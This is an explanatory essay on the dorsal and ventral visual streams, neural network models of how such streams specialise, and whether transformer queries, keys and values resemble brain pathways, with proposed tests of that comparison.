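In *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways*, Baker and Kravitz (2024) trace the two-stream account to work by Ungerleider and Mishkin in 1982 and by Mishkin, Ungerleider and Macko in 1983. These researchers proposed that both streams start in V1, and that the ventral stream serves object recognition and the dorsal stream serves spatial vision.

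Their main behavioural evidence came from two tasks. In the landmark task, a monkey had to choose between two covered food wells, with the reward in the one closer to an object. In the other task, it had to choose between two objects that looked different. Parietal lesions selectively impaired performance on the landmark task, and temporal lesions selectively impaired the choice between objects.

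Task difficulty could explain either result alone, but not both. Parietal damage might have impaired the landmark task because that task was harder and any brain damage would affect it first, but then temporal damage should not have had the opposite effect.

The researchers also had to show that the information came from V1, since other routes lead from the eye to the rest of the brain. They removed the temporal cortex in one hemisphere and V1 in the other, for example the left temporal cortex and the right V1. Signals from the intact left V1 then had to cross the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, to reach the intact right temporal cortex. Cutting this bundle disconnected the two areas without damaging either, so the deficits that followed showed that the monkeys depended on the connection as well as on the areas themselves. The same method, with parietal lesions,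 established the dorsal route.

The streams also relied on V1 differently. Object discrimination depended on the part that serves central vision, while the spatial task depended equally on the parts that serve central and peripheral vision. Brain scans of people later showed a similar division. Blood flow changed in the parietal cortex during a location task and in the occipito-temporal cortex during a task with faces.

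### Goodale and Milner's account of perception and action

In 1992, Goodale and Milner proposed that the ventral stream uses visual information for perception, such as recognising an object, while the dorsal stream uses it to guide movements as they happen.

Their best-known evidence came from patient D.F., whose brain damage mainly affected the lateral occipital cortex, part of the ventral stream, and spared V1. She had great difficulty perceiving shapes and couldn't report the orientation of a slot, but she turned her hand to the correct angle when posting a card through it. Later scans showed no object-selective activity in her occipito-temporal cortex, but strong activity in her parietal cortex when she grasped objects.

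D.F. could use the slot's orientation to move her hand but not to describe what she saw. A division between identity and location doesn't explain this well, because both tasks required the same information. Goodale, Milner and colleagues concluded that the brain has separate systems for "the different uses to which vision can be put".

D.F.'s case is one half of a double dissociation, which also requires patients who can describe an object but can't guide their hands to it properly. D.F.'s abilities also had limits. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* (Han and Sereno, 2024) recounts an experiment in which she had to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole. She could align her hand with one edge but couldn't combine two orientations into a whole shape. This suggests that the dorsal stream normally gets some of its information about shape from the ventral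 stream.

### From separate routes to connected networks

Baker and Kravitz describe each of the two visual streams as a recurrent heterarchy, a network with feedback in which areas influence one another without a fixed ranking. They rejected the common diagram of two arrows leaving V1 with no links between them in a review they helped write with Ungerleider and Mishkin more than a decade ago, and again in 2024.

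Part of their evidence is anatomical. V1 sends signals directly to V2, V3, V4, V6 and the motion area MT, so information can skip supposed stages, and most connections run in both directions. Lesion studies also provide evidence against a strict sequence, in which signals would reach area TE, near the front of the temporal cortex, only through V4 and area TEO. Extensive damage to V4 and TEO left the basic firing rates and selectivity of TE neurons largely intact. In another experiment, removing TE impaired visual recognition, but removing TEO did not.

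Each stream also has several end points. Baker and Kravitz count six major sets of connections from the ventral stream to other regions, including areas involved in memory, emotion and reward, and three from the dorsal stream. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* links these three to spatial working memory, visually guided action and navigation, so neither "where" nor "action" covers all the dorsal stream's functions.

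Several connections also run between the streams. Diagrams usually show MT as part of the dorsal stream, but it connects to both, and an analysis of its connections placed it closest to the early visual areas. Some researchers have proposed a third stream, specialised for social perception, that runs from V1 through MT to the superior temporal sulcus.

### Shape in the dorsal stream and location in the ventral stream

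Recordings and brain scans show that each stream contains information once assigned to the other. In 2008, Konen and Kastner scanned people's brains and reported that both streams represent an object's shape, size and viewpoint in similar ways. In 2016, Hong and colleagues used electrical recordings and found that explicit information about location increases along the ventral stream.

These findings are consistent with the lesion studies, because the temporal cortex could represent an object's location even if the landmark task depended on the parietal cortex.

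The two streams may also represent the same property differently. Lehky and Sereno recorded from neurons in monkeys and found that those in the front of the temporal cortex distinguished shapes more finely than those in LIP, a parietal area. But populations of LIP neurons represented an object's location almost perfectly, while those in the temporal cortex represented only rough relations such as "above" or "next to".

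Han and Sereno used artificial networks to test whether one stream has to get such information from the other. They separately trained two unconnected networks on images of a figure made of a T-shirt, trousers and a shoe, shown in one of nine places and one of four orientations. One network learned to tell whether the items were in the normal order, and the other learned where the figure was and which way it pointed.

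A separate decoder could then read location and orientation from the identity network, and identity from the spatial network. Each network kept more of what was useful for its own task. The identity network retained more about orientation than location, and the spatial network retained more about the order of the items than about whether the shoe was a sandal. So a pathway can contain information about location because recognition uses it, without any input from a spatial pathway. The brain's streams may still exchange information, and the patient D.F. is evidence that they do.

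### Reasons to keep the two-stream account

Baker and Kravitz still consider the two streams a useful description, because areas within a stream are more densely connected to each other than to areas outside it, and so should influence each other more and have more closely related functions. This grouping is especially relevant to brain damage, which usually affects regions much larger than a single area. The anatomical argument relies on measurements of connections, and most of the detailed ones come from animals.

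Han and Sereno add a computational argument. They trained networks to report the identities and locations of several items of clothing at once. Networks with two branches, which joined only near the end, were more accurate and took less time to train than networks with a single branch. The advantage grew with the number of items.

One likely reason is that separate branches need fewer connections. Two fully connected layers of 200 units each have 40,000 weights between them. Splitting both layers into two separate branches of 100 units leaves 20,000. Han and Sereno also trained each branch on its own task before joining them, which may have contributed to the result. Specialisation doesn't require separate branches, though. They cite work by Dobs and colleagues in which a network with a single pathway developed specialised parts for faces and objects.

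### Two branches that specialise through prediction

Artificial networks also let researchers change the wiring, the input and the training task independently, which they can't do in an animal. In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) tested whether two branches of a network would specialise if both had the same input and training goal.

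Researchers trained convolutional networks to predict the next part of an unlabelled video from what came before. One network had a single branch. The other split after its first layer into two branches with the same structure, each half as wide, which joined again at the end. Before training, the two branches differed only in their random starting values.

The researchers then compared the networks with recordings from five visual areas in mice watching short films. For each brain area and each network layer, they made a table of how similar the responses to different clips were. If an area's table agrees with a layer's, clips that produce similar responses in one also do so in the other.

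The single-branch network resembled the mouse's ventral areas but was no better than an untrained network at matching VISam, the most dorsal area. In the two-branch network, one branch became more like the ventral areas and the other more like the dorsal ones, and the network matched VISam much better. Using more than two branches didn't help.

Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that prediction creates a conflict, because a network has to ignore an object's motion to represent its shape, and ignore its shape to represent its motion. A single branch ends up favouring shape. But having two branches is not enough to separate shape from motion. When the researchers trained the same two-branch network to name the actions in videos, both branches became ventral-like.

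A simple classifier was also better at recognising objects when it used the ventral-like branch, and better at identifying the direction of moving dots when it used the dorsal-like one. Even when only 20% of the dots moved together, the classifier using the dorsal-like branch was right almost 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This resembles the crossover in the lesion studies, although the researchers read information from each branch rather than damaging it.

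"Dorsal" here means sensitive to motion. The experiment shows a split between shape and motion, but not between identity and location, because no test measured how well either branch located an object. The division into streams is also less clear in mice than in primates. In a follow-up, Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) first trained one branch to estimate the viewer's own movement, and this was enough to control which role each branch took.

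### Different goals or different input

The brain's dorsal and ventral streams get different mixtures of magnocellular and parvocellular input. In *A Dual-Stream Neural Network Explains the Functional Segregation of Dorsal and Ventral Visual Pathways*, Choi, Han and colleagues (2023) asked whether this difference matters more than the task each stream performs. They built a network with two branches and assigned each a role.

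WhereCNN received a wide, coarse view of an image and learned to predict where people would look, while WhatCNN received a narrow, detailed view centred on one point and learned to name objects. WhereCNN selected eight points in turn, and WhatCNN combined the information from each. Both branches had first learned to recognise objects in the same collection of photographs.

The researchers compared the branches with brain scans of 11 people who had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. For each small region of the brain, they predicted the response to the film from a weighted sum of a branch's internal activity. They fitted the weights on 81% of the data and tested them on the rest. WhereCNN generally predicted dorsal areas better, and WhatCNN generally predicted ventral areas better.

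Choi and colleagues then trained versions in which the branches differed in only one respect. Branches with different tasks but the same view reproduced the division between the streams fairly well, while those with different views but the same task failed to. Branches that differed in both reproduced it best. They conclude that the streams' different goals matter more than their different input from the retina.

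The summary measure is the average size of the difference between the two branches' predictions, regardless of which branch did better. It would also be high if one branch predicted every area better than the other. The plots of individual areas are therefore better evidence, and for the full model they show dorsal and ventral areas on opposite sides. The network imitates only the difference in spatial sampling, leaving out the difference in timing that makes the dorsal stream more sensitive to motion.

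The choice of goal is also open to dispute. Choi and colleagues trained their dorsal branch to direct the eyes, but according to *STSBench* (2026), Mineault and colleagues concluded that the dorsal stream is best suited to estimating one's own movement.

In the preprint *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues dispute the idea that each stream needs its own goal. Models trained on tasks specific to each stream predicted human brain responses poorly. A network with one self-supervised goal did better when training also encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike. This is consistent with Bakhtiari and colleagues' view that one goal can be enough, but specialisation may also depend on how the brain arranges its neurons in space.

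### Blurred, colourless early input

Newborn babies see little colour or fine detail. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* that this early limitation helps to create magnocellular cells, which are insensitive to colour and fine detail. Cells that develop early would adapt to blurred, grey input, and others would adapt to colour and detail later.

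The researchers trained two copies of a convolutional network to classify photographs. One received sharp colour images for all 200 passes through the data. The other received blurred, grey images for the first 100 passes and sharp colour images for the rest. They then examined the 48 filters in the first layer, each of which responds to a pattern in a small square of the image.

After the blurred start, many filters responded mainly to coarse patterns and hardly to colour, as magnocellular cells do. The remaining filters varied more, and responded more strongly to fine detail, colour or both. The network trained only on sharp images had no such magnocellular-like group. The result held in five runs with different starting values and in several variants of the network. The filters had another 100 passes to adapt to sharp colour images, so the result isn't a trivial effect of the early images.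 But these are filters within one layer of one network, and nothing keeps their signals apart afterwards.

The blurred start also made the network rely more on shape. The researchers tested it with images that combined, for example, the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. An earlier report of the work, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024), in *An account of the genesis of the parvo- and magnocellular division*, gives these figures:

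| Network | Answers that match the shape | Answers that match the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp colour images throughout | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| Blurred, grey images first | 31.1% | 10.0% |
| The same, without its 10 least colour-sensitive filters | 7.8% | 4.3% |
| The same, without its 10 most colour-sensitive filters | 23.4% | 10.2% |

The magno-like filters are clearly important for recognition, but this test can't show that they matter specifically for shape. Guessing among the 16 categories would match the shape about 6% of the time, so the network could hardly recognise anything without these filters. Vogelsang and colleagues infer that the filters drive the preference for shape, which is a stronger claim than the figures support.

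In the LGN, magnocellular cells respond best to changes about twice as fast as those that best drive parvocellular cells. The researchers trained networks on videos to test for a similar link. When training began with blurred videos, the filters that varied most over time were also coarse and insensitive to colour. Networks trained on sharp videos showed the same tendency less clearly, so early blur isn't the only possible cause.

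The experiment shows that experience could produce part of the distinction. It does not show that this happens in animals, where the two kinds of cell already differ in the retina. The researchers accept that some of the organisation may be innate, but they cite indirect evidence for the role of experience from children who were born blind and gained sight through cataract surgery. These children start with fairly sharp, colourful vision, and later have difficulty with faces, global motion and the completion of shapes. However, early blindness could itself cause these problems. Early blindness also impairs temporal vision, in which magnocellular cells excel, less than spatial vision, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those cells depend on blurred early vision.

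## Comparing attention components with brain pathways

Researchers have compared queries, keys and values with the two visual streams, the layers of the cortex and the brain's memory systems. These comparisons differ in the role they assign to each component. For example, queries carry information about location in one comparison and about the goals of the current task in another. Evidence for one comparison is therefore not evidence for the others.

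### Query-key matching as a "where" pathway

Zhang and colleagues called query-key matching a "where" pathway and the values a "what" pathway. They credited the idea of two pathways to Trevarthen and Schneider, who proposed that the brain locates objects and tells them apart by separate routes. This idea led them to look for a split in transformers, but they considered its relevance to biological vision beyond the scope of their work.

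Even so, the word "pathway" implies more than a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues also write that the two pathways "separately maintain semantic and spatial information", which suggests that the two kinds stay apart from one layer to the next. They didn't test this, and their clustering combined many layers into one set of features, so it couldn't show whether information in one layer's values ends up in the next layer's values or its queries.

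### Queries, keys and values in the layers of the cortex

König and Negrello propose a hypothesis about the brain itself. They compare the wiring inside a hypercolumn of the visual cortex with a transformer block, which is an attention layer plus the feed-forward network that follows it. The cortex is a sheet of tissue with six layers, numbered from the surface down. One can think of the visual cortex as made up of hypercolumns, small blocks that run through all six layers and each process one part of the visual field.

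| In a transformer | Proposed counterpart in the cortex |
|---|---|
| Token | The activity of one hypercolumn at one moment |
| Token's starting vector | Input from the thalamus to layer 4 |
| Value | Signals from layer 4 to layers 2/3 |
| Query | Feedback from other areas that arrives in layer 1 |
| Key | Sideways connections between hypercolumns, in layers 2/3 and 5 |
| Softmax | Inhibition, through which strong matches suppress weak ones |
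| Attention heads | Groups of neurons with shared input but different context |

The proposed mechanism relies on large neurons in layers 2/3 and 5 with branches that extend up to layer 1. Feedback to these branches carries information about goals and expectations, while the sideways connections carry information about the features in neighbouring hypercolumns. When the two coincide, they produce a match signal. Inhibitory cells weaken the poorer matches, and the result controls how much of the signal from layer 4 gets through. König and Negrello insist on this order because a transformer also computes the matches and normalises them before weighting the values.

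In this scheme, values carry "where" as well as "what", so location is not reserved for the queries and keys. The signals that count as values in the primary visual cortex come from the eye by way of the thalamus, and each hypercolumn receives them from its own part of the visual field. König and Negrello compare attention with circuits inside one brain area, while Zhang and colleagues borrowed their labels from routes between areas, so evidence for one comparison would not support the other.

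König and Negrello have also changed their scheme. In the March 2026 version, the column itself was the token. In the October version, the token is the column's momentary activity, and the column is the mechanism that updates it. This is closer to a transformer, where the weights stay fixed while the vectors change with every input. But a transformer applies the same three projections to every token, whereas each hypercolumn has its own synapses.

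### Departures that the cortical mapping requires

König and Negrello concede that the cortex has no exact softmax and no explicit table of attention weights. Signals in the cortex also circulate through feedback loops during processing, while a transformer's layers run once, in order. The thalamus supplies only about 10–15% of the synapses on the neurons that receive its input, so most of their input comes from within the cortex. The original transformer diagram corresponds to about one and a half of the proposed cortical modules, and König and Negrello add stages to complete the pattern.

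Transformers and brains also learn differently. Engineers train all three projections together by backpropagation, which sends error signals back through the whole network. The brain has no known equivalent. König and Negrello suggest that it may need at least two kinds of local learning rule, one that builds up the values from sensory input and one that strengthens synapses when feedback and sideways signals coincide.

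The cortical mapping also differs from a transformer in whose value gets through. In a transformer, a match with token j brings in token j's value, whereas in the cortical mapping a hypercolumn's values come from its own layer 4 and the match controls how strongly they pass. In the earlier example with three patches, patch A shows a cat and has the value (1, 0). Attention to its neighbours changed this to (0.53, 0.47), which is nearly half car. Scaling patch A's own value by a gain g can only produce (g, 0), which contains no car.

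To bring in a neighbour's content, the sideways connections would have to carry values as well as keys. König and Negrello may intend this, since they say that each hypercolumn routes information over its neighbours' states. But then keys and values would share connections, and the mapping would lose part of the anatomical separation between them.

König and Negrello support learned matching with a 2004 study in which Betsch and colleagues analysed videos of natural scenes. The edge orientations that tend to occur together in these scenes resemble the pattern of long sideways connections in the primary visual cortex. This is good evidence that the wiring reflects the statistics of the visual world, but weaker evidence that it resembles queries and keys, because a fixed connection links the same two places whatever the animal is looking at, while attention weights change with each input. König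 and Negrello treat fixed wiring as a limiting case, and propose that current activity and feedback select among the matches it favours.

Other researchers have matched the attention formula to different parts of the brain. König and Negrello describe a proposal by Granier and Senn in which whole cortical areas act as attention heads and the thalamus combines their outputs. Kozachkov and colleagues propose that astrocytes, brain cells that are not neurons, do part of the computation. Because the formula fits several different circuits, a good fit alone doesn't show which of them, if any, the brain uses.

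### Predictions about layers and card sorting

König and Negrello make several predictions but present no new data. Neurons in the same hypercolumn should respond similarly to simple patterns but differently when a scene or task provides richer context. Changing the context should affect layers 2/3 and 5 more than layer 4. Match signals should come first, then inhibition, then any change in how well the values are transmitted.

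The prediction about layers would not distinguish their proposal from many others. Any theory in which feedback and sideways connections convey context would predict much the same, because these connections mostly reach layers other than layer 4. The predicted order is more specific, since it follows from the attention formula. Similarly, König and Negrello say simulations would be informative only if they predicted more than a generic network with feedback does.

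They also propose an experiment with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and work out the rule from feedback on whether they are right. The rule then changes without warning, while the cards in view remain the same. The query would represent the current rule, the keys the attributes of the cards, and the values would carry the chosen object, its location or the response.

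Each component then predicts a different failure:

- Disrupting the feedback should make it hard to update the rule, so people would keep sorting by the old one.
- Disrupting the sideways connections should impair matching, even in people who know the rule.
- Disrupting the signals from layer 4 should stop the chosen response from getting through.

König and Negrello say that failing to find these dissociations would count against their mapping. They would first have to show that the same assignments work in a simulation. Researchers would also need to disrupt one kind of connection without the others, which is difficult when all three meet on the same neurons.

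### Keys as addresses in memory

A key-value memory matches a query to a key and returns the associated value, much as a library search matches a catalogue entry and returns the book. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021) connects transformers with a model of the hippocampal formation, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. In this model, queries and keys represent place, and values represent sensory content, so an animal's sense of where it is can retrieve what it previously saw there.

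This division resembles the one Zhang and colleagues reported, but here "place" means the animal's position in its surroundings, not an object's position in an image. The modellers chose which component would represent place, so the model can be evidence that such a division is useful for memory, but not that training produces it in ordinary transformers.

In *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), Gershman, Fiete and Irie make a more general proposal that doesn't depend on space. They argue that the brain could plausibly implement a key-value memory by dividing the work between the hippocampus and the neocortex. They note that people can recognise something as familiar without recalling anything about it. A key-value memory could produce this if a cue matched a key but failed to retrieve the value.

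The paper calls these connections speculative but suggests a way to test them. People can remember similar things as more different than they were. The proposal implies that this effect should be reversible in long-term memory, presumably because the keys have moved apart while the values are intact. Nobody had tested this when the paper appeared.

### Whether queries, keys and values form pathways

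Neuroscientists describe the dorsal and ventral streams as pathways because each has its own cells and carries signals through a series of areas to its own targets, and because damage to one can spare the other. Zhang and colleagues' comparison can hold for some of these properties without holding for all.

Queries, keys and values occupy separate sets of numbers in a network, much as the visual streams occupy separate cells. All three come from the same running vector x, but this alone doesn't rule out the comparison, since both streams start in the primary visual cortex. The larger difference is that each stream processes its signals in several areas, whereas the network computes a value from x with a single matrix multiplication and mixes it with other values in the next step.

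The streams also receive different mixtures of magnocellular and parvocellular input, whereas the query, key and value projections all receive the same vector. RoPE is closer to the brain in this respect because it adds position only to the queries and keys, but engineers designed that difference. The difference in input may also matter less than it seems, since Choi and colleagues found that differences in task explained the two streams better than differences in input did.

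Queries, keys and values resemble brain pathways least in how separate they stay from one stage to the next. The values' output goes into the running vector, and the next layer computes its queries, keys and values from that vector. None of the query's content is passed on directly, so it influences later layers only by changing the attention weights. In Qwen3-VL, location information even crossed from the values of some heads to the queries of others.

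In Baker and Kravitz's revised account of the visual streams, the brain resembles a transformer more closely, because it also mixes information between routes. But areas within a stream are still more densely connected to each other than to areas outside it, whereas queries in successive layers are not directly connected.

A set of directions in the running vector would be a better candidate for a lasting pathway, because the running vector persists between layers. In DINOv2, its position part kept the layout of the patches through all 12 layers. If later queries and keys mainly read those directions, while values mainly read and wrote others, the network would have something like two routes through it. A pathway would then consist of the directions and the heads that use them, not the queries or keys alone.

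The older diagram, with two arrows leading away from the primary visual cortex, looked more like a transformer than the revised account does, because in the revised account areas influence each other in both directions. Stable Diffusion does feed its output back when it generates a picture, because each denoising step starts from the result of the previous one. But this loop returns an entire image to the start of the network and doesn't connect a later layer directly to an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues didn't use the loop when they analysed a photograph, since each run of the network started from the photograph with noise added.

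The two kinds of "where" also have different uses. The dorsal stream represents location, and the areas it projects to use that information, for instance to guide a hand. The match between a query and a key produces a score used only to set how much of a value passes. This is more like controlling attention than knowing where things are. Choi and colleagues' network combined the two ideas by having its "where" branch choose the points from which its "what" branch took detailed views.

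Goodale and Milner's account is a closer parallel because it divides the streams by what vision is used for, not by the information each stream contains. Similarly, queries and keys are computed from the running vector for matching, while values are computed from it for delivery. But this parallel doesn't support assigning location to one and identity to the other, because it allows both to contain the same information.

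If the parietal cortex controlled what reaches the temporal cortex in the way that attention weights control values, damaging it should blur recognition, since equal weights blend all the values together. In the monkey studies, parietal lesions impaired the landmark task but largely spared the choice between two objects. This suggests that the parietal cortex does not play that role, but the evidence is not conclusive because the monkeys could look at each object in turn, which might have compensated for the loss of such control.

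### Grouping and attention

Several researchers have compared vision transformers with brains or behaviour, but most used whole patch vectors or attention maps. Such results can be evidence that transformers resemble biological vision without supporting any particular role for queries, keys or values.

The name "attention" may be misleading. Mehrani and Tsotsos argued in 2023 that self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, which links parts of an image that belong together. For example, a patch of a horse may draw on other patches of the horse whether or not the task is to find a horse. Attention in the psychological sense selects what matters for a task. If they are right, query-key matching should be compared with how the visual system assembles objects, not with how it directs attention to places.

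In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023), 72 students judged whether two dots on a photograph were on the same object, for a set of 1,020 trials. They were right about 90% of the time. They answered faster when the dots were on the same object, and fastest when those dots were also close together, as one would expect if attention spreads gradually through an object.

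The researchers also compared queries, keys and values separately. They took these vectors from the last layer of DINO, DINOv2 and MAE models and measured how similar each patch was to the patch under the outer dot. Then they checked whether the most similar patches lay inside the same labelled object. Queries and keys did about equally well, and both did better than values.

This seems to conflict with Kim and Cho's finding that values in DINOv2 match parts of objects better than keys do, but a difference between the tasks could explain both results. Kim and Cho matched patches across photographs, where information about location can mislead. Location is useful for grouping patches within one photograph. Vectors that contain only identity would merge two elephants standing side by side, while vectors that also contain location could keep them apart. If keys contain more information about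 location, they would do better on the grouping test and worse on the matching test.

Together, the two results give some support to the claim about location in queries and keys, but it is indirect because keys might also separate the elephants by colour or lighting. Adeli and colleagues describe the advantage of queries and keys as a general observation, without separate scores for each component. This test measured agreement with outlines that people had drawn around objects, not with participants' reaction times.

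*Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) used only the keys to model reaction times. A simple program started from the central dot and spread step by step to patches with similar keys. When both dots were on the same object, the program needed more steps to reach a more distant second dot, just as people needed more time. A model in which the similarity between patches fell steadily with distance would predict this too, so the result is weak evidence about what the keys contain.

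In a larger comparison, *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, the same group (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) used whole patch vectors from nine networks instead of separate attention components. They trained a small network on about 30,000 other pairs of dots to judge from these vectors whether both dots were on the same object. Judgements based on DINOv3 were right 91.9% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the better of two vision transformers trained on labelled images. DINOv3 also predicted people's reaction times best.

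A convolutional network trained to imitate DINOv3 reached 86.7%, although it has no queries, keys or values. Supervised transformers also predicted human behaviour better after they were trained to reproduce the similarities between patches in a self-supervised transformer. This resemblance seems to depend on which patches have similar vectors. Attention may help a network learn those similarities, but it isn't necessary for them.

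### A transformer with memory and a cue

In most vision transformers, the attention layers receive no signal specifying what to attend to. Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025), in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, added a memory that feeds back into attention. They used rewards to train the model to detect a change in the orientation of one of four striped patches. A cue at the start of each trial indicated where a change was likely.

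The cue affected the model much as it affects monkeys and people. When the cue had been fully reliable in training, the model detected about half of all 10-degree changes at the cued location, but only about 15% of those elsewhere. Its attention weights were higher at the cued location when the cue appeared, evened out when the patches appeared, and shifted back to the cued location just before a change was due.

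Morgan and colleagues then altered the attention weights directly. This affected detection when done at the moment of the change, but had little effect when done during the cue. They compare this with experiments that stimulate the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct gaze and attention. The result supports comparing attention weights with the brain's control of attention, which is a better match than a stream that represents location.

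The experiment can't show that the queries and keys carry location, because each of the four tokens corresponds to one fixed place. A weight on a token is therefore also a weight on a place, however the queries and keys come to match. Memory also entered the queries, keys and values together, and the researchers didn't restrict it to one component. They compared three ways of feeding it in, and only multiplying it with the visual signals produced the full set of primate-like effects.

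### Attention maps and brain activity

*Neural Attention Maps Alignment in Vision Transformers and Mammalian Visual Cortex* (Jalil, Qazi and Iqbal, 2026) compares image-segmentation models with activity in the visual cortex of mice that had seen the same images. It reports a significant correspondence for both self-attention maps and convolutional maps, across different parts of the visual cortex and types of neuron. Because convolutional maps also match, the correspondence isn't specific to attention. An attention map also combines a query with many keys, so a match with the brain can't be attributed to the query or the keys alone.

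*Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte, 2025) uses attention to link a network to the brain. The researchers took patch vectors from a pretrained network such as DINOv2 and trained one new attention layer to predict brain scans of four people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. Each brain area had a learned query, which determined which patches the model used to predict that area's response. The keys combined each patch's content with its position.

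They compared this with five other methods. One was ridge regression, which gives every feature at every position its own weight. Another learns a fixed map of which parts of the image matter to each area, and uses the same map for every photograph. The table shows how much of the explainable variation in brain activity these two methods and the attention layer predicted, using features from DINOv2:

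| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 5 | Person 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Fixed map for each area | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Attention, one query for each area | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The attention model predicted brain responses best in all four people and used about 28 million parameters, compared with about 900 million for ridge regression. Most of its advantage came from areas that respond to categories such as faces or bodies. A face can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a map that follows the face should predict these areas' responses better than a fixed map. This makes routing by content a plausible account of what these areas do, although a good prediction doesn't show that the brain uses the same mechanism.

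"Where" is also a poor general label for query-key matching, because the same kind of query and key can select by location, content or both. With the learned queries for V2d, an early visual area, the attention maps depended on location, not content. The maps for a body-selective area followed bodies, and those for a face-selective area followed faces but also favored the left side of the image.

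In preliminary tests, Adeli and colleagues found that DINOv2's own queries predicted brain activity slightly better than its values, so they used the queries throughout. They mention this in one sentence and give no numbers, but it is the most direct comparison of the components with brain data among these studies. If values formed a "what" pathway, one might expect them to predict areas selective for faces, bodies and words better than queries do.

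A small difference of this kind is weak evidence that queries and values contain different information. The queries of all 12 heads in DINOv2's base model together have 768 numbers, as many as the running vector. If the matrix that produces them has an inverse, as a square matrix usually does, a linear model can recover the normalised running vector exactly from the queries. The same is true of the values. The queries and values would then contain the same information, and one might predict brain activity better merely because its most useful features have larger numbers and are easier to learn from limited data.

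### How to test the comparison with the two streams

This problem is a reason to compare single heads. In DINOv2's base model, a head's query has 64 numbers, too few to reproduce the whole running vector. Researchers could show people photographs in which each category appears equally often in every part of the frame, and scan both parietal and temporal areas. They could then run the same photographs through Stable Diffusion, where Zhang and colleagues found the split, and use each head's query, key and value separately to predict activity in each area.

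The comparison with the two streams would gain support if queries and keys predicted parietal activity better than values did, and values were better at predicting temporal activity. The pattern would have to hold in most heads and layers and be stronger than for random projections of the running vector with the same number of entries, since any projection retains some information about both location and identity.

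Even a clear crossover would show only that the components and the streams contain similar information. To justify calling the components "pathways", researchers would also need to find a double dissociation within the model, and then show that spatial information in one layer mainly affects matching in later layers and that category information mainly affects the content that later values pass on.

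If the photographs are balanced in this way and there is enough data to detect a difference, the comparison would fail if values predicted parietal activity as well as queries and keys did. It would also fail if queries and keys were the better predictors in some heads and values in others. The binding and gaze heads in Qwen3-VL give some reason to expect this second result, although they come from a different kind of model.

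An experiment could test whether the dorsal stream acts as a gate, controlling what the temporal cortex receives. Researchers would show a monkey two objects together while it kept its gaze fixed, and temporarily silence part of its parietal cortex while recording from the temporal cortex. If parietal signals work like attention weights, temporal neurons that had favoured the relevant object should shift towards a blend of both. If those neurons still favour that object but the monkey loses track of the object's location, the parietal area represents location without acting as a gate.
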